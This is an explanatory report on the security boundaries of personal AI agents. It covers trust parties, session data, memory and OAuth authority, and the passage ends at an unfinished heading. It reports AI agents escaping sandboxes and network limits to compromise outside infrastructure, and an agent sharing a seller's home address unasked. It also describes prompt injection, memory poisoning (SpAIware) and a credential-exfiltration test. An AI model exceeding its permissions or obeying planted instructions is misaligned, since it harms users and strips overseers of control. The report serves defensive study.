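# Security boundaries of personal AI agents that use third-party services

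## What is a personal agent, and which parties must its user trust?

A personal agent is an assistant that acts for one person across that person's accounts and devices. It is built on a language model, a program that produces text in reply to text. A chatbot can help someone word an email, but an agent can handle the whole exchange. *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (Ortutay, 2026) describes an agent receiving a coworker's message, working out what the user might want to say and sending the response on its own.

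Personal agents need a good deal of access. Meta's Muse and OpenAI's dots, both announced in September 2026, can reach emails, logins and calendar events, according to *OpenAI Dot vs. Meta Muse* (Parvez, 2026). SiliconANGLE reports that Muse can also reach financial, health and smart home apps. OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run on their own computers, needs similar access. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) lists account credentials, local files, third-party plugins and the keys that let software use a model over the internet. By May 2026, OpenClaw had more than 360,000 stars on GitHub, a code-sharing site, which suggests that many people were at least interested in it.

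### One request through the loop

Pirch and colleagues borrow a definition from the programmer Simon Willison: "An LLM agent runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal." An LLM is a large language model, and a tool is a program that other software can call with set arguments, for instance to search a mailbox or send a message. The model picks the tool, and the host agent, the software around the model, does nearly everything else.

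Suppose a user tells a personal agent, "Read Ana's mail, check my calendar and reply to her with the times I'm free on Friday." Ana is a colleague who wants to meet. The inbox also holds an unopened message from a stranger. The steps below follow the execution model that Pirch and colleagues drew from open-source agents, but use this request instead of their example, which was writing a weather forecast into a spreadsheet.

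1. The host agent receives the request and checks that it comes from someone who may command the agent. It then assembles the model's input: standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools, anything relevant from memory (that the user keeps mornings free, say) and the request itself.
2. The host sends this input to the model. The model returns a piece of structured text that proposes a tool call, here a search of recent mail.
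3. The host parses the proposal and runs the search with the user's credential for the mail service. The service returns Ana's message and, because it is also recent, the stranger's. The host appends both to the input.
4. The host sends the longer input back. The model proposes a look at Friday's calendar, the host runs that call too, and the appointments join the rest. On the next round the model proposes a reply to Ana with two free slots, and the host sends it.
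5. The loop ends when the model's output signals that the task is complete, or when the host reaches a preset limit on the number of rounds. The host then reports to the user.

The model does not access the mailbox directly. It produces text that takes effect only when the host acts on it, so a proposed action could be checked first. The model's input also grows as the agent works. By the time the model drafts the reply, its input contains both the user's request and the stranger's message, and either can influence the draft. Pirch and colleagues examined four such agents (OpenClaw, IronClaw, Nanobot and NemoClaw) and found that all four mix trusted and untrusted data in this way.

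### The four parties

Four parties helped produce that reply: the host agent, the model provider whose servers ran the model, the connected services that hold the mail and the calendar, and the operating system on which the host agent ran. *AgenTEE* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) similarly divides the field into model providers, agent providers, application providers, users and the users' devices. Its trust model assumes no trust between the three kinds of provider.

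| Party | What it can read | What it can do | If it errs or an attacker controls it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host agent | The whole session, the agent's memory and the stored credentials | Decide what goes to the model; run or refuse each tool call | The attacker gains the user's access to every connected service; a bug can let a forbidden call through |
| Model provider | Everything the host sends: the request, both messages, Friday's appointments | Return any text, including any proposed tool call | Private mail leaks from the provider's servers; a bad proposal does harm if the host runs it |
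| Connected service | The data it already stores and the details of each call it receives | Return any content; carry out, alter or ignore an operation | False or hostile content enters the session; the service's own store of data leaks |
| Operating system | The host agent's files and memory, credentials included | Confine the host agent, or override it | No protection inside the host agent can be relied on |

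The parties in these rows are unequal by design. The documentation of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for the connectors between agents and services, makes the host responsible for enforcing security policy and obtaining consent. The host keeps the full conversation. Each server, the program at the far end of a connector, should receive only the context it needs and should not be able to see into other servers, so the calendar service need not receive what Ana wrote. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) accordingly ranks trust under MCP as highest for the host, conditional for the server, and none for the outside services and data that the server uses.

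A connector can deserve its conditional trust and still deliver dangerous content, as the mail service in the example does when it correctly delivers the stranger's message. *How we contain Claude across products*, by Claude's developer, Anthropic, describes a GitHub connector that passes every malware check and then loads a poisoned document straight into the model's input. Anthropic also warns that the operators of remotely hosted tools can change them after the user has approved them, whereas a user can inspect a locally installed tool and keep it at a fixed version.

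The model provider's row covers both whether the company keeps what it receives private and whether the model's output is sound. These are separate concerns because a check in the host agent can stop a bad tool call but can't protect Friday's appointments once they have reached the provider's servers. A user may therefore have to trust the provider to keep data private even where the system checks everything the model proposes.

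### What "trusted" means

In computer security, a trusted component is one that must work correctly for a guarantee to hold, whether or not it deserves confidence. A trust boundary separates parts of a system that different parties control, or that people trust to different degrees. *Clawed and Dangerous* (2026) describes these boundaries as interfaces where assumptions about integrity, confidentiality or authorization may fail, and identifies seven in open agent systems. The mail request crosses several. One is between the user and the agent, which may misread the request if the user knows two people named Ana. Others are between outside content and the agent, between the agent and its tools, and between the tools and the machine they run on.

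*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) defines a security policy as a set of constraints on actions and information flows that a user, administrator or developer sets and that outside content cannot loosen. In the example, the policy might allow the agent to read recent mail and Friday's calendar and to send one message to Ana's address, but forbid it from sending anything anywhere else. This policy also follows the principle of least privilege, under which a component gets only the access its task needs, so an agent arranging a meeting would not get permission to delete mail or move money.

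Least privilege is harder to apply to an agent than to a phone app. An app has a fixed purpose, so its developer can declare the permissions it needs before anyone installs it, but an agent's task isn't known until the user types it. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to comment on an issue in a software project, then asks for a summary of the same issue. The first task needs permission to write in the comment box and the second does not. If the system works out new permissions from the whole conversation, untrusted text already in the conversation can influence them. Wiping the conversation first is safer, but the agent loses its context. In practice, the system can also restrict access only as finely as the service's own permissions allow.

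The trusted computing base is everything that must work correctly for the policy to hold. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* puts four things in it: the operating system, the sandbox that limits what a process can reach, the policy, and the reference monitor, a component outside the model that permits or refuses each action. The base excludes the model, most tools, and everything those tools return. A smaller base is better because there is less code to get right and less for attackers to target.

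Prompt injection is untrusted content that the model treats as an instruction. Suppose the stranger's message asks any assistant that reads it to send some of the user's mail. If the model then proposes to send that mail, an injection has occurred. The user loses nothing if the host refuses the call, and *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* would not count this as a security violation, because the system blocked the prohibited action in time.

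A useful agent can't ignore every instruction it reads. Ana's message is also something the user didn't write, but if it says that she can only do the afternoon, the agent should take that into account. Christodorescu and colleagues distinguish unwanted injection from welcome adjustment by where the new instruction came from and how far it changes the task. Ana's remark narrows the reply that the user asked for, while the stranger's line starts a new task with a new recipient. A person sees this difference at once, but the model receives both as text in one input, and Abdollahi and colleagues observe that it cannot reliably tell trusted instructions from untrusted ones.

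### On the user's machine or in a company's cloud

Where the host agent runs determines who controls the operating system under it. *Your Agent, Their Asset* (2026) describes OpenClaw as running on its owner's machine with full access to the system, so the owner controls both the host agent and the operating system, two of the rows in the table. But OpenClaw uses a leading model such as Claude or Gemini, so Ana's message still goes to a model provider.

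Running the model at home as well closes that route, but others stay open. *Local Is Not a Sufficient Privacy Boundary* (2026) lists several: stored material derived from private data, access by the machine's other users and administrators, and the connections a device uses to send work to a private cloud or report how it is used.

The owner also becomes the administrator. OpenClaw's *Security trust model* allows one trust boundary per gateway, the component that receives messages for the agent. Everyone who can message an agent with tools shares the authority its owner gave it, and anyone who can edit the gateway's settings counts as a trusted operator. When there is a single trusted operator, the agent by default runs commands on the machine without asking. An attacker who steers the model in this set-up could reach files unrelated to mail.

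Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) describes a different arrangement, in which the agent, the user's data and the credentials for connected services all sit on a dedicated virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system, in Meta's cloud. Each of OpenAI's dots also gets a cloud computer, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents* (2026). These agents cannot reach files that exist only on the user's laptop. Anthropic describes the same trade-off for the code that Claude runs inside its chat service, in a temporary container on the company's servers. The container holds little that could be damaged, but Claude cannot work on the user's own files from there, and the security work shifts towards protecting the company's infrastructure and isolating its customers from one another.

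The boundary has moved from the edge of the user's machine to somewhere inside Meta's data centre. Muse runs on Meta's own model, Muse Spark, so Meta fills three of the table's four rows, and only the connected services belong to others. Meta has announced a further version in which the user alone holds the encryption key, "so not even Meta can access it", which implies that in the first version Meta has the technical means to access the user's data. Neither version changes what a permission allows, so an agent that may send mail can still send the wrong mail, just as it could from a laptop.

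*Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (2025) proposes that an agent should keep sensitive data confidential even on compromised infrastructure, and that its customer should be able to verify which model, tools and other agents took part in a job. For phones and similar devices, Abdollahi and colleagues designed a system that puts the agent, the model and third-party applications into separate virtual machines that the device's main operating system cannot read. Its trusted computing base includes the chip and a monitor of about 27,000 lines of code, but not the hypervisor (the software that manages virtual machines), which has about 300,000 lines. The design slowed the agents by less than 5.15%, but this was measured on a prototype board because nobody yet sold chips with the necessary feature. Users must still trust the main operating system to carry their words to the agent.

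### An attacker, a model error or a deceived user

Anthropic sorts the risks by origin into external attackers, model misbehaviour and user misuse, and any of these could cause the agent in the example to send the wrong email from the user's account.

The stranger is an outside attacker, whose obvious method is prompt injection. Attackers can also target the host agent's code by conventional means, without manipulating the model.

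A model can cause harm by mistake, without any attacker. It might address the reply to the wrong Ana, or paste in the whole of Friday's calendar, including a medical appointment. Better models make fewer such mistakes, but Anthropic notes that they are also better at finding unexpected paths to a goal, and it has seen its own models escape a sandbox to finish a task. The most serious case so far involved OpenAI's research agents rather than personal ones. According to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, OpenAI was running internal training and evaluations with some of the models' safeguards switched off. With no outsider directing them, the agents got around their network restrictions, compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster. The boundary that failed was a shared service for fetching software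 packages, which could make outside requests on the agents' behalf.

The user may also be careless (telling the agent to clear out the inbox when they mean only the newsletters) or deceived. In February 2026 an Anthropic researcher tested deception in a controlled exercise. An email that looked like ordinary collaboration persuaded an employee to run a ready-made prompt in Claude Code, the company's programming agent. Among routine setup steps, the prompt told Claude to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude complied in 24 of 25 repeat runs. Because the instruction came from the legitimate user, defences that look for departures from the user's wishes could not detect the attack. Anthropic concluded that only controls in the agent's environment could have protected the credentials, by blocking the outgoing transfer and preventing the agent from accessing the credential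 files.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* defines the policy's aim as preventing prohibited actions, whatever caused them. A rule that calendar entries may be sent only to Ana should hold whether the threat comes from the stranger, the model's own mistake or a prompt that the user pasted in good faith. It can hold only if the parts that enforce it work every time. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that an attacker can look for the 1% of cases missed by a check that correctly refuses unauthorized access 99% of the time, and that nobody can prove a language model will always enforce a policy correctly. Even with perfect enforcement, the policy may fail to capture what the user meant.

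A user who connects a mailbox to a personal agent has to trust someone. The question is which parties a security guarantee may depend on, and in particular whether it may ever depend on the model following its instructions.

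## What data enters the model session, and who can read it?

By the time a personal agent has answered Ana, its model session (the full input the model receives during the task) contains much more than her message and Friday's calendar. The host agent has added instructions the user never sees, text that other companies wrote, and mail from people unconnected to the meeting. The host sends the growing session to the model provider on every round of the loop, so it may send data that enters early several times.

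### What the session holds

OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview* (2026) lists what an agent in a business account can draw on: its instructions, attached files, memory, connected apps, custom MCP connectors, the Slack channel it works in, its schedules and the files it has produced. Products assemble these in different ways. For the request about Ana, a session might build up roughly like this:

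| What enters | Who wrote it | What the task needs | What may come with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| System instructions | The host agent's developer | Rules for calling tools and writing replies | Rules for shopping or travel |
| User message | The user | The request about Ana | Nothing |
| Tool descriptions | The developers of the connectors | How to search mail, read a calendar and send a message | Descriptions of banking or smart home tools |
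| Installed skills | The host's developer, the user or a third party | Directions for using the mail connector well | Directions for unrelated tasks |
| Recalled memory | The agent, in earlier sessions | The user keeps mornings free | A note about the user's health |
| Tool results | Whoever wrote the mail and the calendar entries | Ana's message and the times of Friday's appointments | The stranger's message, the purpose of each appointment and the names of other guests |
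| Files and screenshots | Anyone | An agenda that Ana attached | The rest of the attachment, or every subject line visible in the inbox |

A skill is a packaged set of instructions for a kind of task. Meta wrote skills to teach Muse how to get the most out of each connector (Sheasha, *How We Built Safety Into Muse*, 2026). Skills can also come from strangers, and OpenAI's *App Security Whitepaper* (2026) advises organizations to review outside skills before using them because some skills contain scripts as well as text. The model is supposed to follow skills and tool descriptions, unlike mail. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* points out that MCP tool descriptions, Claude's skills and OpenClaw's add-ons all rely on the model following them, although it is hard to tell where an instruction in a session came from.

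Some of the text the model receives never appears in the conversation the user sees. ChatGPT lets an app show an interactive panel, called a widget, inside the conversation. The widget can send the model short messages that OpenAI calls whispers, for instance to report that the user selected Friday. OpenAI treats whispers as untrusted input and gives them no extra access.

Tool results probably bring in the most surplus data. Searching for Ana's address instead of for recent mail would have kept out the stranger's message, but not the words of anyone Ana had quoted below her own. OpenAI says its apps first list possible items by metadata, such as titles and dates, then fetch content only for the few that the request seems to need, and give the model excerpts from a file instead of the whole. This reduces the surplus, but the software selects text for relevance, regardless of whether the people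 who wrote it would object to a model provider reading it. Privacy International's *Do early steps into agentic AI respect our needs for privacy* raises the related question of what happens to the data of a user's family or employer. Ana chose to write to a colleague, but the colleague's settings determine which other companies read her message.

Passwords and access tokens are an exception, since OpenAI and Meta both keep them out of the session.

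### How data passes from one service to another

MCP separates the calendar service from the mail service, but the model reads what both return and uses the whole session to write the next tool call. Nothing in the session ties a sentence to the service it came from. Private information can leak without an attacker, even when each service does what the agent asks. For example, if the agent emails Ana that the user is free "after the hospital appointment at two", Ana and both mail providers learn about an appointment that was previously only in the calendar.

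Who can read the user's data depends on which tool the agent uses. *An AI Agent Execution Environment to Safeguard User Data* (Stanley, Verma and colleagues, 2026) notes that saving a file to cloud storage reveals it to the storage company, while emailing it reveals it to the mail provider and the recipient. According to OpenAI, a connected app in ChatGPT gets only what the model puts into each request, not all of the user's stored memories, and custom apps should not get the full conversation unless a call includes it. But OpenAI also says that the model can use memory when it writes a request, so a detail the user mentioned months ago could end up with a booking service. If that service is a custom MCP app, OpenAI has no control over how long the developer keeps the data, and OpenAI tells customers to treat anything they send to the app as shared with a third party.

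Data that an agent gives a third party in one task can also come back in a later one. In an example from Stanley and colleagues, a user asks an agent to check in for a flight, and the agent gives the airline a passport number. Later the user asks the agent to fetch the airline's confirmation and email it to a friend. The confirmation may contain the passport number, although the second task doesn't require it. Each request looks harmless on its own, so to notice the risk, someone has to remember that the airline already has the passport number.

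### Live queries and synced copies

An agent can access a mailbox or folder in two ways. With a live query, it fetches data from the service when the user makes a request. With a synced copy, the agent's operator fetches the data in advance and searches its own store.

ChatGPT supports both live queries and synced sources for business customers. OpenAI says that for a live query, ChatGPT retrieves only the excerpts it needs, uses them as temporary context and builds no search index. To sync a source, it retrieves all the content that the user or an administrator has authorized, splits it into chunks, encrypts and stores them, and indexes them for search. It then checks the source every hour for changes to the files and their access permissions.

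If the user deletes a file, a live query will no longer find it, but a synced copy may keep it until the next hourly check. The copy also adds a second place from which the data could leak and a second set of controls for the user to manage. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* warns that controls on direct app actions "do not necessarily restrict information retrieved from synced data", and that the settings for what to sync do not necessarily restrict live actions either. An administrator who switches off an app's ability to read files might thus leave the same files searchable in the index. Changing an app's permission doesn't disconnect the account; the user has to do that in the settings, and the outside service may have a separate control for unlinking it. OpenAI says that it promptly deactivates the index and schedules it for deletion when a customer disables a synced app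 altogether.

OpenAI also stores data from live queries. It treats the results like other chat content, so the workspace's retention settings apply to them. Its compliance logs also record the requests ChatGPT sends to an app and the items returned, even when the data is otherwise temporary. OpenAI keeps these logs for 30 days, and a customer's administrators can export them and keep them longer. If the user in the example has a work account, the employer may be able to read the search for Ana's mail and at least some of what it returned.

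### Memory that outlasts the session

Memory is data that the host agent saves in one session and adds to later ones. In Meta's example, it lets Muse remember a friend's dietary restrictions before sending out dinner invitations. Memory can also bring data into tasks it wasn't retrieved for. An agent that reads the calendar to answer Ana might save the fact that the user goes to hospital on Fridays, then recall it a month later while planning a trip.

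In its analysis of the launch of OpenAI's ChatGPT agent, Privacy International reported that ChatGPT could store some data from connected services in its memory if the user had memory switched on. ChatGPT users can delete individual memories, and Muse users can tell it to forget specific things. But OpenAI's help page describes app permissions as separate from memory, so ChatGPT may still remember what it read in a user's calendar after the user withdraws access.

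A memory from one person's session may also enter another person's, depending on where they use the agent. OpenAI's workspace agents keep a separate memory for each user in ChatGPT but one memory per channel in Slack, where several people may be talking to the same agent. The agents do not carry memories between ChatGPT and Slack.

Saved text can also do harm if the model follows it as an instruction. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* analyses SpAIware, an attack on ChatGPT's Mac app. A prompt injection in an untrusted document or website caused the app to save an attacker's instructions as a memory. From then on, the app sent the user's conversations to the attacker's server. Closing the original document did not help, because the instructions were now saved in the app's memory, which was supposed to hold the user's own preferences.

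The boundary between outside content and this trusted store failed first. The paper identifies two further failures. The app could contact any server at any time, even when the user's request didn't call for it, and no rule stopped it from sending information from the user's memories to an untrusted destination. A limit on either could have protected the conversations even after the bad memory was in place. OpenAI patched the app in September 2024, closing the route by which the data left.

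Hostile content saved to an agent's memory remains after the user closes the session and can affect every later one, including sessions that contain no hostile content of their own. A host agent therefore needs to treat saving a memory as an action with consequences, like sending mail. OpenAI's workspace agents log each time they read, write or delete a memory, so an administrator can at least find out later when a bad entry was saved.

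### What the model provider keeps

In an ordinary cloud service, the model provider can read the whole session, even if the connection is encrypted. *Meta AI's Incognito Chat* explains that end-to-end encryption protects a message between two endpoints, one of which is the computer that runs the model. That computer needs the unencrypted text to answer. The company that supplies the computer may also be able to read the session. Cohere's *Security Model* notes that in a conventional service, this company can read anything in the machine's memory.

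Policies and settings then govern what the provider does with the text. Sheasha describes each Meta user's virtual machine (VM) as the main record of that user's data, and says "limited data" leaves it when necessary for inference (running the model) and telemetry (technical reporting on how a system is working). The phrase is vague about the amount, but for a request about Ana's message, the data must include at least the relevant parts of that message. According to XenoSpectrum's *MetaのAI「Muse」は一人1台のクラウドPCで動く* (2026), inference and Muse's browser may both run outside the user's VM.

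Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* reports that Meta may use queries to its models by default, but that users can turn this off. Meta says it does not share Muse conversations or the data in the VM with its advertising systems. It also forbids its staff to look inside users' VMs, though Meta vice president David Singleton told Wired that the company technically could, according to SiliconANGLE. These commitments limit what Meta does with the data, but neither they nor any training setting stops the data from reaching Meta's computers.

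OpenAI's terms vary by account type. By default, it does not train its models on data that apps retrieve for business and education customers, and their workspace settings determine how long it keeps that data. For workspace agents, the stored material can include prompts, messages the agent wrote, records of connector calls, memory activity and generated files. When OpenAI launched its ChatGPT agent, Privacy International found that consumers' "Improve the model for everyone" setting, which permits training, was on by default, and argued that OpenAI should ask for consent first. Retention and training settings are separate from app permissions on OpenAI's help page, so a user can forbid ChatGPT to send mail while still allowing OpenAI to train on the mail it reads.

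OpenAI also lets enterprise customers hold the master keys that protect their stored data. If a customer withdraws a key, OpenAI can no longer read the data it protects. This does not yet work with synced apps. It also does not hide a session while the model is processing it, because the model needs readable text.

### Ways to narrow what the provider can read

A user who does not want to depend on the provider's policies can run an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download, on their own hardware. NVIDIA promotes one such model, Meta's Muse Glimmer, for always-on agents that process data locally. It has 30 billion parameters and can run on a single graphics processor. The user must still trust the device, the host agent and the connected services. The agent will probably be less reliable, because the best cloud models are more capable, and a weaker model may be more likely to write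 to the wrong Ana.

One compromise is to split the work between a small local model and a large cloud model. Minions, a system built by the Stanford University group Hazy Research, does this with data stored on the user's device. The group's *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025) reports that Minions cut the cost of using the cloud model by a factor of 5 to 30 with little or no loss of quality, but that most of the feedback was about whether people could chat privately with a model in the cloud. Sending less text to a provider does not make the chat private, because the provider can still read the text it receives.

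Confidential computing is an attempt to close this gap. The model runs in a trusted execution environment, a protected area that the processor isolates from the rest of the machine. Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer* describes processors that encrypt the memory of an entire VM, so that neither the operating system underneath nor the cloud company can read it. Before sending anything, the user's device needs to know that it is talking to such an environment and that the right code is running there. The check is called remote attestation. Meta's *Building Private Processing for AI Tools on WhatsApp* (2025) describes how this works when a WhatsApp user asks for a summary of some messages:

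1. The user's device opens a connection to the protected environment and obtains measurements, which serve as fingerprints of the code running there.
2. The device compares the measurements with a ledger of approved code that a third party maintains. If they don't match, it does not connect.
3. It encrypts the request with a temporary key that Meta and WhatsApp cannot access.
4. The model processes the request inside a confidential VM, where the text is readable only to the code that the device has checked.

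The user has to trust the chip's manufacturer, the approved code and whoever checks the measurements, but no longer has to trust every employee who can log in to a server. Cohere, for example, uses an attestation service run by Intel, so on a server with Intel chips, the same company makes the chip and checks the measurements.

The code can also be wrong. Meta had the security company Trail of Bits audit the WhatsApp system before launch. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) reports several vulnerabilities that broke the system's privacy guarantees, all of which Meta has since patched. The auditors traced the risk to data that the system used without including it in the measurements or validating it properly. If an operator can change such data, the system can behave differently while its fingerprint still matches. The audit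 is a good argument for outside inspection, and evidence that a correct attestation does not by itself prove that a system keeps data private.

Who can read encrypted data also depends on who releases the decryption keys. Anthropic has studied a design in which a keyserver, a separate machine that holds the keys, releases them only to an environment that can prove it is secure. Anthropic acknowledges that the keyserver ultimately determines what counts as trusted, and says it is exploring versions in which other parties validate the code and run independent keyservers. Without those parties, a user would be relying on the provider to block its own access to the data. Pattern Labs and Anthropic treat the owner of the model, the owner of the data and the company running the service as separate parties, and a system designed to protect a model's weights from thieves may not hide a user's mail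 from the model's owner.

Apple's Private Cloud Compute follows the same general idea. According to *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*, Apple Intelligence, the company's set of AI features, uses it to send demanding tasks to Apple's data centres. The post describes this kind of service as one in which even an operator with full control of the servers cannot read the user's data. Apple also makes the phone that sends the data, so its customers depend on one company for both the device and the servers. OpenAI has announced plans for a similar service. In *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, who heads OpenAI's team for this work, lists software updates and incident handling among the unsolved difficulties. Each update changes the code that users have agreed to trust, and engineers who cannot see the data have less information for investigating incidents.

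Meta has promised to bring this protection to its personal agent with Muse Confidential VM, a planned version whose encryption key only the user would hold. In September 2026 Meta said it would release this version later that year, but it does not appear to have done so by early December. In its announcement, Meta did not explain how the session would stay private if the model runs outside the VM. Encrypting the stored copy of Ana's message would do little to protect it if the host then sent the message in readable form to another server. Running the model in a protected environment too, like the one WhatsApp uses, could solve this.

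### Treating the provider as an outsider

Another option is for the host agent to withhold private data from the model until the user agrees to share it. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) surveys 21 permission systems, only one of which addresses the risk that private data reaches the model provider's servers. That system, GAAP (Guaranteed Accounting for Agent Privacy), built by Stanley and colleagues, treats the model provider as an outside party, like the airline or the mail service, and requires the user's permission before it shows any of them a private item.

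Users of GAAP refer to private data by name. For example, someone who wants to know whether they can vote asks "Given my age, am I eligible?" without typing their age. The model receives the request and the names of stored items, such as "date of birth", but not their values. It then writes a plan, which is a short program of tool calls and conditions. An interpreter on the user's side runs the plan, looks up the values and labels each one with its origin. The labels travel with the data, so a message that contains a date of birth also carries that label. Before each call to an outside service, the interpreter checks whether the user has allowed that item to go to that recipient. If it has no answer on record, it asks the user and can save the answer for next time.

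GAAP also logs past disclosures. In the airline case, the log records that the airline has received the passport number, so GAAP treats the confirmation as possibly containing it and checks for permission before sending the confirmation to the friend. Tool descriptions can make this more precise, for instance by recording that an airline never returns a password. The user must be able to trust those descriptions, and Stanley and colleagues propose that an open-source community write and inspect them.

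In the GAAP paper's tests, the system blocked every attempt to disclose data without permission, including attacks that succeeded against other leading systems. It reduced agents' task completion rate by up to 10%. The guarantee does not depend on the model's behavior, because the interpreter applies the user's decisions mechanically.

The method works better for data that the agent only needs to copy, such as a passport number, which a plan can enter into a form without the model ever seeing it. But something has to read Ana's message to learn that she can only do the afternoon. GAAP can pass the text to a model, but only if the user permits the provider to see it. For much of a personal agent's work with mail, the user may have to choose between letting the provider read a message and doing without the agent's help. GAAP also cannot protect anything the user types directly into a request,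 and the provider still learns when and in what order the requests arrive.

GAAP protects only confidentiality. It is not designed to stop the stranger's message from tricking the agent into deleting Friday's appointments, because the deletion would not have to reveal private data to anyone new.

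## What authority does a connected service hand over?

A stranger's message can make an agent delete Friday's appointments only if the calendar service accepts the deletion, which depends on a permission the user may have given months earlier. *Your team's AI assistants are already signed in to work* (Heaton, 2026) lists four ways assistants get into work accounts: the user clicks Allow on a consent screen, hands over saved passwords, creates a long-lived access key, or runs the assistant on a laptop, where it can see whatever the user can see. The consent screen is the most common and usually relies on OAuth, a standard that lets software act in someone's account without knowing the password.

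### From the consent screen to revocation

MCP uses OAuth for connections over the internet. Suppose a user is connecting a mailbox for the first time, and the mail service runs the MCP server. The steps below follow Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026).

1. The host agent sends the mail service a request without a credential. The service refuses it and tells the host where to find the authorization server, the system that identifies users and issues tokens. The refusal can also name the scopes that the host should ask for, such as reading mail.
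2. The host opens the user's browser at the authorization server. The address it opens includes the host's identity, the scopes it wants, the service that the token is for and a return address.
3. The user signs in on that page, so the host never handles the password. A consent screen shows which software is asking and what it wants to do, and the user allows or refuses.
4. The browser returns to the host with a one-time code, and the host exchanges the code for an access token. It must also present a secret that it generated before opening the browser, so a thief who intercepts only the code can't use it.
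5. The host attaches the access token to every request it makes. When the token expires, the service rejects it. If the authorization server also issued a refresh token, the host can trade that for a new access token without involving the user.

Requests made with a stolen access token look legitimate to the service, so Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) recommends short-lived access tokens. This limits what a thief can do with one token, but an agent with a refresh token can keep getting new access tokens without asking its owner again. An agent that was given access to a mailbox in January may still be reading it in December.

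To end this access, the user has to revoke the permission, usually in the mail service's account settings. The authorization server then stops issuing new access tokens, but an existing token may work until it expires if the service checks tokens without consulting the authorization server. *Access Control for Agentic AI* (Wei and Xiong, 2026) points out that revocation also can't retrieve anything that has already left the mailbox.

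An agent's permissions can also grow. If the host tries to send mail with a token that only allows reading, the service can reply that the scope is insufficient and name the one it needs. The host then asks the user to approve a new token. MCP advises hosts to request the old scopes along with the new one so that the agent can still read mail once it can send it. Scopes therefore accumulate, and a user who approves sending for one reply also approves it for later tasks, unless the host gives up the broader token.

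A host's first request for access may already be broad. When a service doesn't say which scopes an operation needs, the Model Context Protocol (MCP) directs the host to request every scope the service lists, on the grounds that a general-purpose host can't judge which ones matter. Least privilege then depends on how carefully the service's developer wrote the list. MCP's *Security Best Practices* names publishing every possible scope as a common mistake. It also notes that broad tokens are harder to revoke, because revoking one stops every workflow that relies on it.

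In a workplace, a person who clicks Allow may also give the app access to their employer's data. Heaton quotes Microsoft's documentation for Microsoft 365: "by default, a user can consent to allow an app to access their mailbox". An administrator can forbid this, or allow it only for apps from verified publishers that request permissions marked as low-risk. Google Workspace has similar controls.

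### What the service can check

When the host calls the mail service to send the reply to Ana, the service can check that the token is genuine and unexpired, that the authorization server issued it for this service, and that its scope includes sending. It can also check that the user may send from this account. The reply to Ana passes these checks, but so would an email sending the whole inbox to the stranger.

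Wei and Xiong describe how a user's restriction is lost between the policy and the service's check. Their example starts with the policy "send summary *S* to Alice". The credential for this task permits sending mail, and the service checks only that the token is valid. Each step verifies something, but the final check covers neither the summary nor the recipient. In the mail example, the user wanted to send two free slots to one colleague. The token specifies neither the slots nor the colleague, and could hardly do so, because the user granted it before Ana wrote.

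The same thing can happen without an attacker. *AI agents are only as good as the personal information you share* (Grantham-Philips, 2026) reports that Matt Robb, a content creator in Toronto, let Muse sell a computer keyboard for him on Facebook Marketplace. Muse accepted an offer and gave the buyer Robb's home address. When the buyer turned up late at night, Muse messaged him from Robb's account to say "Yep, I'm here!" Robb knew nothing about it. He had put Muse in charge of dealing with buyers, and a permission to send messages allows an agent to share a home address as well as to say that an item is still available.

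Services could narrow the gap with finer scopes, such as one that lets an agent save drafts but not send them. The user would then have to press Send, which helps if they read the draft first. But a scope permits a whole kind of operation, including messages the user wouldn't want sent. Even a scope that covered only Ana's address would let the agent tell her about the hospital appointment. Catching that requires checking the meaning of the message against the task, which the mail service isn't given.

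A service should not rely on the scope alone, which MCP's guidance lists as another common mistake. A token with permission to read files should not open a file that the user is not allowed to open, so the service still has to check the user's own rights.

### Adding up the routes

An agent has authority to perform an action through a connector only if the user has the right to perform it, the token's scope includes it, and the host's tool rules (its settings for which calls it will run) allow it.

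Agents often have more than one route to the same account, and one that works is enough. The agent's authority over the account is therefore the union of what the separate routes allow. If *U* is what the user may do, and *S* and *H* are what the credential and the host's rules permit on each numbered route, then the agent's effective authority *A* is:

*A* = (*U* ∩ *S*₁ ∩ *H*₁) ∪ (*U* ∩ *S*₂ ∩ *H*₂) ∪ …

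Here is the calculation for a mailbox that the agent can reach through a connector and through a browser.

| Route | The user may | The credential permits | The host's rules allow | The agent can |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mail connector | Read, send, delete | Read, send | Read | Read |
| Browser signed in to the mail site | Read, send, delete | Read, send, delete | Any page and any click | Read, send, delete |
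| Both routes together | Read, send, delete | | | Read, send, delete |

The settings page would correctly show the mail connector as read-only. But the browser holds a session cookie, a credential showing that the user has signed in to the mail site. Such a cookie normally isn't limited to certain actions, so the agent could use it to do anything the user can do on the site. To make the agent's mail access read-only, the user would have to sign out of the mail site in the browser, or the host would have to block the site there. A mail password saved for a command-line program would give the agent a third way to access the mail.

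It also matters who enforces each limit. The service enforces the token's scope even if an attacker has taken over the host agent, but that attacker can bypass the host's own rules. In the table, the agent could not send mail through the connector, but a thief who stole the connector's token could. A read-only token would be safer than a host rule that forbids sending. Host rules are still useful because they can be much more specific than the scopes a service offers.

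Permissions for different services also combine. An agent that can read a bank balance and post in a work chat can post the balance there, though no consent screen listed that as an option.

### How Shane Mac's finances reached his company's Slack

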